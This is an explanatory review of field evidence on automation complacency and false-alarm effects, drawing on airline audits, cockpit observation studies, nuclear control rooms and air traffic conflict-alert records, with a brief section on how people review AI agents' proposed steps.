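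### Recorded data and field trials

Airliners continuously record their speed, altitude, control movements and autopilot settings. Many airlines analyse these recordings from routine flights, a practice usually called flight operational quality assurance. Hospital software can log every drug warning and the doctor's response, and researchers have used radar recordings to study how controllers respond to conflict alerts. None of these records depend on someone deciding that an event is worth reporting, and people probably forget about a recorder that is always running.

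A recording shows what somebody did but not why, and it may not show whether they were right. If a doctor overrides a drug warning, for example, the log doesn't show whether the warning was correct, so someone has to review the patient's case. Recordings can also be hard to get. The working group obtained only a few individual examples of recorded flight data, partly because airlines and pilots fear publicity and lawsuits.

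In a field trial, researchers decide who works with the automation, ideally at random. This avoids a problem with all the other sources, where people choose when to use automation and may choose it for the easier work. Field trials suit outcomes that are fairly common and can be verified later, as in trials of computer aids for cancer screening, but they do not suit silent autopilot failures.

People in a trial know they are taking part and may work more carefully for the first few weeks. A trial also measures the net effect of the whole system. If an aid finds 20 extra cancers but makes doctors miss 5 they would otherwise have found, the trial shows a gain of 15. A hospital needs to know the net gain, but a psychologist cannot tell from it whether automation bias occurred.

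### The missing denominator

The share of incidents that occurred with automation in use can mislead unless it is compared with how much crews use automation overall. Suppose automation was in use in 60 per cent of an airline's incidents and for 90 per cent of all its flying. The odds that automation was in use are 60 to 40, or 1.5, among the incidents and 90 to 10, or 9, across all flying. Dividing 1.5 by 9 gives one sixth, so the odds of an incident in automated flight are about one sixth of those in manual flight.

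The 60 per cent was only a numerator, because incident and accident files leave out the flights on which nothing happened. To calculate a risk from it, a researcher has to find out from another source how much people use the automation.

Even with the denominator, one sixth may be a badly wrong estimate of automation's effect. Crews mostly fly by hand near airports, where there is more to hit and less time to recover. Suppose the airline had 100 incidents in a million flying hours, divided as follows.

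| Phase and control | Hours | Incidents | Incidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, automated | 800,000 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Near airports, automated | 100,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Near airports, manual | 100,000 | 40 | 40 |

In these figures, automation is still in use for 60 per cent of incidents and 90 per cent of flying. Near airports, however, the incident rate is the same with and without it. Automation appears safer overall only because nobody in this example flies by hand in cruise. If 50 of the automated incidents had happened near airports and ten in cruise, the incident rate near airports would have been 25 per cent higher with automation than in manual flight, and the overall odds would still have favoured automation six to one.

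Breaking the data down by phase does not remove every such difference. Crews may hand over to the autopilot when the weather is bad or when they are tired, which would make automation look worse than it is. The less a researcher knows about why crews chose automated or manual flight, the less reliable a comparison between the two will be.

### Waiting for enough failures

Suppose that an automated system fails once in 10,000 uses and people miss 30 per cent of the failures. They then miss one failure in about 33,000 uses, so a researcher who wants to observe ten misses needs about 333,000 uses. An airline with 1,000 flights a day that uses the system once per flight would need eleven months to reach that number, and somebody would have to identify every failure, including the ones the crews missed. Ten misses among 33 failures would still give an imprecise estimate of the miss rate, with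 a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 16 to 49 per cent.

The systems mentioned at the start fail once in 10 million hours, so at the same miss rate, it would take 333 million hours to record ten misses.

Line observations therefore rarely contain enough failures. The working group had LOSA data on 9,155 flights. At one use per flight and one failure in 10,000 uses, those flights would contain about 0.9 failures and 0.3 misses on average. The chance of seeing at least one miss would be about 24 per cent.

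Researchers who observe no misses can still calculate an upper limit on how common misses are. If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which is close to e to the power −*np* when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So after zero events in *n* occasions, the upper 95 per cent limit for the probability is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. A NASA study of monitoring by airline crews covered 60 flights. If its observers had never seen a particular lapse, that lapse could still occur on up to 5 per cent of flights.

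The laboratory result concerns the proportion of failures that people miss, so the relevant *n* is the number of failures, which is easy to confuse with the number of flights. No missed failures in 9,155 flights would limit missed failures to about one in 3,000 flights. But if only one failure occurred in those flights and the crew caught it, the data would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/*n* breaks down for such a small *n*.) A long record without a missed failure may therefore be very good evidence that passengers are safe, but almost no evidence of how well crews monitor automation.

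### The 2013 report on flight path management

No source avoids all these problems, so it makes sense to combine several. The FAA examined pilots' use of automation in 1996, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group updated that work in its 2013 report. The report covered the systems that control an airliner's path and speed, including the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system (the computer into which pilots enter their route).

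The group used:

- 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide, all with final investigation reports by July 2009;
- 734 ASRS reports, which it selected from more than 1,000 found by keyword search (the search began in 2001 according to the main text and 2002 according to an appendix, and ended in 2007);
- summary data from the 9,155 LOSA flights, and more than 2,200 observers' narratives about crews whose use of automation they had rated as either outstanding or poor to marginal;
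- interviews with eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and one training organisation.

Subgroups of members read each accident and incident report and had to agree on how to code it. The online form covered the systems involved, problems with design, operation or training, threats and errors, and undesired states such as a wrong altitude. The group took its categories for threats and errors largely from LOSA, to compare accidents with ordinary flights. It accepted the conclusions of the original investigators and reporters without analysing the events again. Requiring agreement guards against one person's odd reading, but it does not show how often two independent readers would have chosen the same codes.

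The group concluded that automation had contributed significantly to safety, but that pilots sometimes relied on it too much and hesitated to intervene. Pilots also still confused autopilot modes and made mistakes programming the flight management system. The table gives some of the figures behind these conclusions.

| Problem coded | Accidents | Major incidents | ASRS reports |
|---|---|---|---|
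| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots' understanding of the automation inadequate | 34% | 30% | 5% |

Pilots who filed ASRS reports often described automation that surprised them, but their reports seldom showed that they had not understood it. Accident investigators identified poor understanding about seven times as often. The data cannot separate two possible explanations. Accidents may involve worse understanding than minor incidents do, or pilots may be slow to recognise or admit their own ignorance, while investigators who know that the aircraft crashed may be quick to find it.

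Overconfidence, the code closest to laboratory complacency, was applied to seven of the 26 accidents (27 per cent). That is enough to show that professional crews sometimes trust automation too much, and that this can lead to deaths or serious damage, but too few for a good estimate of how often it contributes to accidents. Even if the 26 accidents were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 48 per cent. They were not a random sample, because the group included only accidents in which control of the aircraft's path or energy played a part. About 60 per cent of the ASRS reports involved an error in using the flight management computer, but a high share was to be expected because the reports came from a search for automation terms.

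The figures for malfunctions show how much case selection can matter. Malfunctions posed a threat on about 20 per cent of ordinary LOSA flights, in 15 per cent of the accidents and in more than half of the major incidents. According to the working group, investigators often chose to examine those incidents because something had failed unexpectedly. Taken alone, the major incidents would make malfunctions look exceptionally dangerous. The LOSA figure also suggests that airline crews deal with equipment problems quite often, even if they almost never meet the silent automation failure of a typical experiment.

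The figures for cross-verification, in which one pilot checks the other's entries and actions, are more useful because they have a denominator. Cross-verification errors occurred in almost 60 per cent of the accidents, more than twice the proportion of LOSA flights. Taken at face value, the odds of an accident were more than three times as high on flights with such an error. This probably overstates the effect, since investigators had hindsight and a reason to look for missed checks. Still, observed crews who skipped a check rarely suffered for it. The group suspected that crews had learned from reliable systems that checking brings little reward, and one airline called the problem a "lack of suspicion". Laboratory researchers would expect this mechanism, but the evidence for it here consists of observers' narratives and airlines' opinions.

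Another LOSA result seems to support the laboratory findings even more strongly, but the same observer recorded a crew's errors and rated its monitoring. Observers rated monitoring and cross-verification as poor or marginal on 36 per cent of flights without an automation error, 49 per cent of flights with one, and 62 per cent of flights where the crew mismanaged the error and another problem followed. An observer who had just watched a crew enter the wrong altitude might well mark down their monitoring for that reason alone. A count of specific checks, made before anyone knew how the flight would go, would be much better evidence.

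Some of the comparisons are invalid. Communication errors between pilots appeared in almost 40 per cent of accidents but seldom in LOSA, mainly because the group counted missed callouts and briefings as communication errors, while LOSA counted them as procedural errors. The report's main text says pilots chose the wrong autopilot mode in 27 per cent of accidents, which would be seven, but an appendix mentions only two. The table below that remark lists two kinds of mistake, so "two" may refer to kinds rather than accidents.

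The working group also doubted the common belief that minor incidents are early versions of accidents. In its data, manual flying errors tended to occur with a difficult transition from automated control in the accidents, with fatigue in the major incidents, and with bad weather in the ASRS reports. It concluded that the number or type of incidents cannot always predict accidents. An experiment that agrees with incident reports may therefore be a poor guide to accidents.

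The report is good evidence that experienced crews rely too much on automation and skip checks. But it has no comparable figures for crews working without the automation, so it cannot show how much automation changes monitoring, or confirm or refute the size of the laboratory complacency effect.

### What regulators have done since

The FAA used the group's preliminary results in a 2013 safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand. In 2016, ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, built on the full report in its *Recommendation 16-10*. The committee wanted airlines to replace policies about using automation with policies about managing the aircraft's path, for which pilots would remain responsible at all times. It also found that many airlines defined the monitoring pilot's role but gave little guidance on the tasks involved.

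Progress was slow. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the FAA was still drafting its guidance in February 2022 and was citing persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation. The United States described the draft to other governments in *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*, a paper for the assembly of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The FAA published the final version, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that November, nine years after the working group's report. It gives guidance and recommended practices on manual flying, automated systems, monitoring by pilots and control of the aircraft's energy, but an advisory circular of this kind does not by itself bind airlines.

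The changes could produce better field evidence than the report that prompted them. ACT ARC recommended that airlines regularly check their new policies against operational data, and many airlines had already repeated LOSA audits several years apart. If some airlines adopted the guidance earlier than others, researchers could compare how often crews at each airline carried out specific checks before and after the change. Such a study would have a denominator and a comparison group, although it would be weaker than a randomised trial.

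### Matching the evidence to the claim

Showing that something can happen takes much less evidence than showing how often it happens. The table lists the weakest field evidence that could test each kind of laboratory claim.

| Laboratory claim | Weakest field evidence that could test it | Why weaker evidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trained professionals can show the effect at all | One well-documented accident or incident | An anecdote may not rule out other causes. Even a good case can confirm the claim but not refute it. |
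| People check reliable automation too seldom | Line observations that count checks against a standard based on the real failure risk | Incident reports omit most skipped checks that did no harm. |
| People miss problems that the automation does not flag | Work records in which somebody later checks every case independently, or a random sample | People cannot report what they never noticed. |
| People follow wrong automated advice | Logs of advice and responses, with a later check of which advice was wrong | Incident reports omit most of the wrong advice that people rejected. |
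| False alerts make people slower or less likely to respond to true ones | Logs of all alerts and responses at places with different false-alert rates | A file of ignored alerts does not show how many others people answered. |
| People respond worse to their first automation failure than to later ones | Recorded responses to every failure of one kind, with each person's earlier failures | Accident files contain too many of the bad responses. |
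| More automation helps in routine work and hurts when it fails | Recorded data on routine work and on failures, from similar sites with different degrees of automation | Line observations contain too few failures. |
| An aid changes overall performance by a particular amount | A field trial, or a staggered introduction with a comparison group | People may use the aid mainly for easier or harder work. |

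## Complacency in monitoring

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency*, in 1993. In the abstract, they present their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Participants supervised an automated system, either as their only task or alongside others. The automation's reliability was constant in one condition and varied in another.

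After about 20 minutes with the automation, people who had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So the failures were visible, and participants could stay attentive long enough to catch them when they had nothing else to do. Automation whose performance keeps changing may remind people to check it, though detection rates alone cannot show what participants were thinking.

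Automation at work mostly resembles the experiment's constant condition. An airliner's altitude alert, for example, chimes at the same point in every climb for years. If the experiment's result carries over, busy operators will neglect the equipment that works best. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, professional experience would not reliably protect them. But the experiment gives no reason to expect complacency in operators with only one thing to watch.

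### Monitoring on 60 airline flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, recorded what crews did on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot with considerable experience of line observation, watched from the cockpit's spare seat. He tried to note every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small, and whether anybody corrected it. He and Dismukes call these departures deviations rather than errors because some were sensible in the circumstances.

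| Kind of deviation | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Use of checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| Total | 899 | 161 (18%) |

Monitoring failures accounted for 43 per cent of the deviations. In 113 cases a pilot did not make a required check. On one flight, for instance, the first officer set a new altitude during the descent, and the captain, distracted by conversation, did not verify it. In another 67 cases the crew failed to keep track of the aircraft itself. One crew was so busy planning a way around bad weather that neither pilot noticed a message about the fuel system.

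The remaining 211 monitoring deviations were callouts that a pilot made late or not at all. About two thirds of them (Dismukes and Berman give both 137 and 140) involved the callout "1,000 feet to go", which a pilot has to make shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude. An automatic chime sounds at about the same moment. A call made only after the chime is no longer an independent check, so Dismukes and Berman counted it as a deviation. They estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time.

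They also estimate that crews deviated on well under 1 per cent of all opportunities. One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each wrong in several ways. The two estimates are compatible, but the low one averages over many checks that pilots rarely skip, so it is a poor guide to how well they perform a check that a machine duplicates.

Dismukes and Berman had only one observer on each flight, so they could not test whether a second person would have recorded the same deviations. Berman judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. Both problems probably matter most in the busiest parts of a flight. The crews had also agreed to his presence and may have been more careful than usual, so the normal rate of missed calls may be higher than the one in three level-offs he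 recorded.

### Reliance on automation, workload and habit

In these data, the altitude call comes closest to the laboratory effect. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots may become complacent about it because the chime is so reliable. But if somebody has set the automation wrongly, the aircraft may not be preparing to level off, in which case no chime sounds and a pilot who has come to wait for it gets no warning.

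But they also give reasons that have little to do with trust. A pilot has only a few seconds to make the call and must watch the altimeter closely while handling other tasks. If an air traffic controller speaks at that moment, the pilot is right to listen first and call late. The count of missed calls does not distinguish between these cases.

The timing of the deviations doesn't distinguish between the causes either. Monitoring deviations clustered in climb and descent, and their total number was unrelated to the length of the flight. If attention faded during long quiet periods, one would expect more deviations in cruise. However, pilots also have the most altitude calls and cross-checks to make during climb and descent, and an observer can count a missed call but can't see a lapse of attention in cruise. The evidence for workload is also mixed, since crews on the 15 flights that were running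 late did not deviate significantly more than the others.

The checklist errors are the best reason to doubt that automation is the main cause of poor monitoring. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or called it correct when it was not. One captain replied "On" about an air supply that was off. Pilots have often set such items by hand a few moments earlier, so no automated aid has indicated that the setting is right.

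Dismukes and Berman attribute some of these lapses to expectation. A pilot who has found a switch in the right position on a great many flights may look straight at it and see it in that position even when it isn't. Pilots then check less carefully over the years, because when they skip a check they usually get no sign that anything was wrong. This could happen just as easily when they check a colleague's work, or their own, as when they check a machine's.

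Dismukes and Berman open their report with a 2005 crash. A Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual instead of automatic. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. They apparently mistook the warning that followed for a different one, and they passed out from lack of oxygen as the aircraft kept climbing. All 121 people on board died. Nobody had turned on the automatic pressure control, so the crew first overlooked a switch setting rather than an automation failure, and calling them complacent would be too simple.

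Complacency about automation therefore looks like a special case of a wider tendency to stop checking whatever is nearly always right. The laboratory effect may still occur in the cockpit, where crews have reliable equipment and competing tasks. But better automation, or less of it, would probably prevent only some of the 391 monitoring deviations. A good test would compare how often the same crews, at similar workloads, miss callouts that an automatic alert duplicates and callouts that have no such backup. This comparison would provide the second condition needed to test relative validity.

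### Who catches the errors

The 6 per cent catch rate for monitoring deviations is not comparable with the detection rates in experiments. The experiments measure how often participants notice a machine's failure, such as a gauge fault, while the 6 per cent is how often somebody put it right when a pilot skipped a check. The flying pilot usually has more urgent things to do than point out a late callout.

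Errors in operating the aircraft are closer to the laboratory measure. Crews, or others such as air traffic controllers, caught 32 of the 62 cases in which a crew had configured a system wrongly, and 14 of the 18 errors on the panel where pilots enter instructions for the autopilot. The second rate is 78 per cent, but with only 18 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 94 per cent. These were also human mistakes, and a crew might be slower to notice a fault in the automation itself. Dismukes and Berman cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) in which experienced pilots often failed to detect changes in the automation's mode.

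A low catch rate also partly reflects errors that pilots notice but don't mention. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 per cent of the first officer's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 per cent of the captain's. First officers may notice less, but they may also be reluctant to correct a superior. In simulator studies by Orasanu and colleagues, both captains and first officers most often explained their silence by saying that they had seen the error and thought it too minor to mention. The second most common explanation was that they had not noticed it.

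Other studies found higher catch rates than the 18 per cent on Berman's flights. Klinect and colleagues (1999) reported that crews in line audits caught 36 per cent of errors, and Thomas and Petrilli (2006) reported 63 per cent in a flight simulator. If the difference is real, crews catch a larger share of errors in simulators than on real flights, contrary to the usual fear that artificial settings exaggerate human failings. But much of the gap could exist because Berman deliberately recorded trivial deviations, which most auditors would ignore and crews have little reason to correct.

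Audits link poor monitoring to poor handling of errors, but in the line observations that the FAA's working group used, the same observer judged both. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of the major airline accidents that it attributed to crew error over 12 years. According to Dismukes and Berman, the accident reports were not detailed enough to show how often the monitoring pilot had missed the error and how often he or she had seen it but not mentioned it. Training pilots to look more carefully would help only with the errors they had missed.

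### Monitoring in nuclear control rooms

Complacency seems especially likely in a nuclear power station during normal operation, because little appears to happen. In *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk about a field study of operators, Roth described a common assumption that monitoring in such periods resembles a vigilance task, in which a person spends a long time watching for a rare signal.

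Roth, Mumaw, Vicente and Burns studied operators at two nuclear plants during normal operations and published the study in 2000 as *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*. The two control rooms had different interfaces, yet the researchers found strong consistencies in what made monitoring difficult and in the strategies operators had developed to make it easier. Two plants are a small sample, but the different interfaces make it less likely that the strategies were specific to one control room.

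The operators in the study devised ways of monitoring better, which counts against the idea that people who supervise reliable systems are merely passive. The study contradicts the 1993 experiment much less, because participants there also monitored well when they had no other task. Monitoring is a central part of a control room operator's job, whereas a pilot fits it around flying, talking on the radio and entering data. If control room operators began to miss things when phone calls and paperwork increased, the laboratory finding would apply to them too.

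Operators who monitor actively may still miss faults. They cannot attend to every indicator equally, so any strategy that concentrates on the informative ones gives less attention to others, probably including some that have never given trouble. Researchers can describe a strategy by observing normal operations, but to learn how many real faults it would miss, they would need enough actual faults, or faults injected in a simulator.

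### The right amount of checking

Moray and Inagaki objected to the whole idea of complacency in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the word in safety investigations, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. They argue that even a perfect monitor cannot look at everything at once, so researchers can show complacency only by comparing how often the operator checked with how often he or she should have.

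An invented example shows how much the best rate of checking can vary. Suppose a person loses one point of work on other tasks with each look at the automation, and *d* points for every minute a failure goes unnoticed. A person who looks every *T* minutes will notice a failure after *T*/2 minutes on average. If there are *f* failures a minute, the total loss is 1/*T* + *fdT*/2 points a minute. Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second, and the total is smallest when *T* = √(2/*fd*).

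| Situation | Failures | Cost of each minute's delay | Best interval between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 12 an hour | 10 points | 1 minute |
| Rare failures, low stakes | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10 points | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Rare failures, high stakes | 1 in 10,000 hours | 10,000 points | 11 minutes |

A pilot who checks every 11 minutes in the high-stakes case will take over five minutes, on average, to notice a failure. This would look like gross inattention in an accident report, even though the pilot was checking at the best possible rate. A student who checks every two minutes in the laboratory is checking half as often as they should, and so is complacent by this standard, but their total loss rises only from 2 to 2.5 points a minute.

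The example also shows that Moray and Inagaki's standard is difficult to apply, because someone has to decide how heavily to penalize failure. If the penalty for each minute's delay is a million points instead of 10,000, the best interval falls from 11 minutes to about one, and the same pilot counts as badly complacent. An experimenter can set the penalties and tell the participants, but reasonable people could disagree by a factor of a hundred about what they should be in a cockpit.

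*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies an optimal-checking test to data from an earlier flight simulation. In that model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the formula above calls for checking more reliable automation less often. The standard for good checking therefore depends on the details of the model.

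People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently by the sampling model's standard, which fits the 1993 result. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, and the paper treats this as inconsistent with complacency. This is a good argument against the idea that people check less as their trust grows, but a weaker one against the idea that they check too little, because someone can improve steadily and still check too little throughout.

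Dismukes and Berman judged crews by their airlines' procedures, which may not prescribe the best amount of checking. They consider whether airlines should accept that crews will often make the altitude call after the chime, and concentrate instead on preventing wrong altitude settings. If that is the better policy, many of the late calls were sensible ways to save effort.

Other lapses are harder to excuse. On 11 of the 60 flights the approach was unstabilised, and eight crews continued past the height at which their airline required them to abandon it. All eight stabilised the aircraft before landing, one of them only 200 feet above the ground. Dismukes and Berman wonder, though, whether one of the limits, 1,000 feet, is completely realistic, because five of the eight crews had stabilised by 500 feet.

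Crews can't easily learn from experience how much checking is enough. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 flights, and 460 of the 518 deviations had no discernible outcome beyond a small loss of protection. Pilots learn from such experience how rarely a check finds anything, but not how much harm a rare miss could do, since few pilots survive a crash and return to work. In terms of the formula, they learn *f* but not *d*, and will tend to check too seldom where failures are both rare and disastrous.

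### The dispute over folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubt that complacency explains anything. They use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as scientific. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argue that no evidence could refute such models, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

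The charge that complacency is a circular explanation is most convincing when applied to accident investigations. Suppose investigators write that a crew missed a wrong altitude setting because the pilots were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed setting, the investigators have just renamed the event. If the crew had caught the error, nobody would have concluded that the theory of complacency was wrong.

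Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the related concepts of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation against this kind of criticism. They replied that a large body of empirical studies supports each concept and that researchers can define each in measurable terms. This is a good answer for those three, but it supports the concept of complacency only indirectly. Someone can trust a system deeply and still check it as often as its failures warrant, so a valid measure of trust is not a measure of complacency.

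The 1993 experiment is a better defence. If its participants had detected failures equally well with constant and variable reliability, that would have counted against the theory. The single-task result also limited where the theory applies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no evidence could refute it. But Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh mainly measured detection and inferred complacency from it, and their abstract puts the word in quotation marks. The objection about relabelling therefore holds until researchers also measure how often people check and compare that with a defensible standard. The warning about stretching the idea is also fair, because many of the lapses on Berman's flights had plausible causes other than trust in a machine.

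Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Much of Dismukes and Berman's study already does this. It found that crews missed about a third of the altitude calls. Readers can accept that figure even if they dispute the study's remarks about complacency, and an airline can act on it without determining the pilots' state of mind.

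### Logs of people supervising AI agents

Performance records also need careful interpretation, including logs of how people supervise AI agents. These agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and they may ask a person to approve some of the steps. Suppose a user reads 60 per cent of the proposed steps in the first week and 5 per cent three months later. The user may have become complacent, or may have learned that the agent is reliable.

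A drop in reading does not by itself show whether a user has become complacent or made a reasonable choice, because the log of approvals might look the same in both cases. Suppose reading a step takes one minute and one step in 1,000 is harmful. If a harmful step takes 20 minutes to repair, reading saves at most 1.2 seconds per step on average, and the user is right to stop. If a harmful step destroys 100 hours of work, reading could save up to six minutes per step, and the user should read every step.

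Researchers can sometimes identify poor checking without knowing exactly how often users should check. A user who approves a 200-line change half a second after it appears has not read it. Researchers can also test whether users read risky steps more often than harmless ones. When two steps are equally likely to fail, the one that would do more damage deserves more attention, so a user who approves the deletion of a database as readily as a spelling correction is probably checking badly. To estimate the optimal rate of checking, independent reviewers would have to review a random sample of approved steps, count the harmful ones and assess the damage each caused.

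## Responses to alarms with many false alerts

Engineers install alarms to call people when something looks wrong, because nobody can check everything all the time. Alarms work only if people still respond to them after many false alerts. Psychologists call it a cry-wolf effect when people then respond to true alerts more slowly or less often.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate alarm can give mostly false alerts when the events it detects are rare. Suppose a system warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close, and it sounds in 99 per cent of real conflicts and 1 per cent of harmless encounters. If 100 of every 100,000 encounters are real conflicts, the system sounds for 99 of them and for 999 of the 99,900 harmless encounters. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or 9 per cent, are true.

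Let *p* be the share of encounters that are real conflicts, *h* the share of real conflicts that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of harmless encounters that trigger one. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is then *ph*/(*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For a given detector, this value depends heavily on how rare conflicts are.

| Real conflicts | True alerts per 100,000 encounters | False alerts per 100,000 encounters | Share of alerts that are true |
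|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

Silence, however, becomes more trustworthy as conflicts become rarer. In the 1-in-1,000 case, the system stays silent in 98,902 encounters, and only one of those is a real conflict.

The term "false-alarm rate" can mean either the share of harmless encounters that trigger an alert, here 1 per cent, or the share of alerts that are false, here 91 per cent. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent even though 91 per cent of the alerts controllers receive are false.

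Designers could reduce false alerts by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but it would then miss more conflicts or report them too late. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, gives the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. A system that doesn't know about the planned turn will give an alert. Waiting would avoid this false alert, but in a real conflict it would leave the controller less time to notice the problem, decide what to do and radio the pilot. Because a collision is so much worse than an unnecessary alert, designers accept many false alerts.

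### Compliance and reliance in the laboratory

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when it sounds, and reliance means continuing other work while it is silent. The laboratory claim is that false alarms reduce compliance and missed events reduce reliance.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested the claim with two groups of 12 student pilots. Each pilot used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display, on which a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An alert warned of conflicts. In its simple on-off form, it gave the first group ten false alerts and missed ten conflicts per 80 aircraft. For the second group, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold, so it gave 16 false alerts and missed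 only four conflicts.

The results support the claim about reliance. Pilots in the second group steered the cursor with about 11 per cent less error on average, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. The evidence on compliance is much weaker. Both groups took about nine seconds to respond, with no significant overall difference. The second group was about a second slower in some conditions, such as when the cursor was easy to control. With the on-off alert, however, pilots complied more readily with the system that gave more false alerts.

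This was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because the share of alerts that were false rose only from 22 per cent (10 of 46) to 28 per cent (16 of 58). Wickens and Colcombe warn that the effect may be larger when fewer than half of alerts are true.

Effects are larger in experiments with more false alarms. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two from 1995. Getty and colleagues found that most responses were quick when at least 39 per cent of alarms were true, but slow when only 25 per cent were. Bliss and colleagues used alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most participants responded to roughly the percentage of alarms that were true, which is called probability matching. If 75 per cent of alarms are true and people who do this cannot tell which ones, they will ignore a quarter of the real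 emergencies.

Ignoring an unreliable alarm is sometimes the right choice. If a person loses one point for each response and 20 for ignoring a true alarm, they should respond only if more than 5 per cent of alarms are true. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students could earn a bonus of up to €8. A controller who ignores a true alert may cause a collision, so responding makes sense even if only one alert in a thousand is true. The stakes alone could therefore make professionals comply more than students do.

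Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 256 participants, in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When no more than half of the alarms were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered (the cry-wolf effect). In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data before deciding, and the effect was much smaller. The effort a check took made no difference, but adding another task changed how people responded.

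### Radar records from five American facilities

Air traffic controllers in the United States have a real system of this kind, the conflict alert, which warns them that two aircraft are about to lose the required separation. It does not tell them what to do, so a false alert wastes attention but does not recommend a wrong manoeuvre.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to classify each alert as true or false. They also recorded whether an aircraft changed its trajectory, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost separation. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. They found no association between a facility's share of false alerts and non-responses to true alerts, delayed responses or losses of separation. Controllers had often acted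 before the alert.

The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), has slightly different totals, with 495 alerts, 45 per cent of them false. The share ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. Facilities with more false alerts had more non-responses, but there was no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts. Controllers who respond sensibly would produce this pattern, because a false alert usually needs no response.

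Classifying alerts involves some guesswork. An alert is true if the aircraft would have come too close without intervention. Once a controller has turned one of them away, researchers can only infer from the earlier tracks what would have happened. They also have to infer whether the controller responded to the alert, because a turn that follows it may already have been in the flight plan. If neither aircraft turns, the radar tracks look the same whether the controller studied the situation and rightly left them alone or ignored the alert.

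The sample of five facilities is also very small. If each facility counts as one data point, the correlation between false alerts and non-responses must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time. The facilities also differ in traffic, airspace and staff, and five data points are too few to adjust for all of these.

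Comparing individual alerts is more informative. The study had about 270 true alerts, or 54 per facility on average. If controllers had matched probabilities as Bliss's participants did, they would have answered about 72 per cent of true alerts at the facility with the fewest false alerts and 42 per cent at the one with the most. With 54 true alerts at each, a statistical test would have had nearly a 90 per cent chance of detecting this difference. But smaller differences would have been harder to detect. If controllers ignored 10 per cent of true alerts at the first facility, they would have had to ignore about 32 per cent at the second to give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result is good evidence against a cry-wolf effect as large as in Bliss's experiment, but it does not rule out a smaller one that could still matter for safety.

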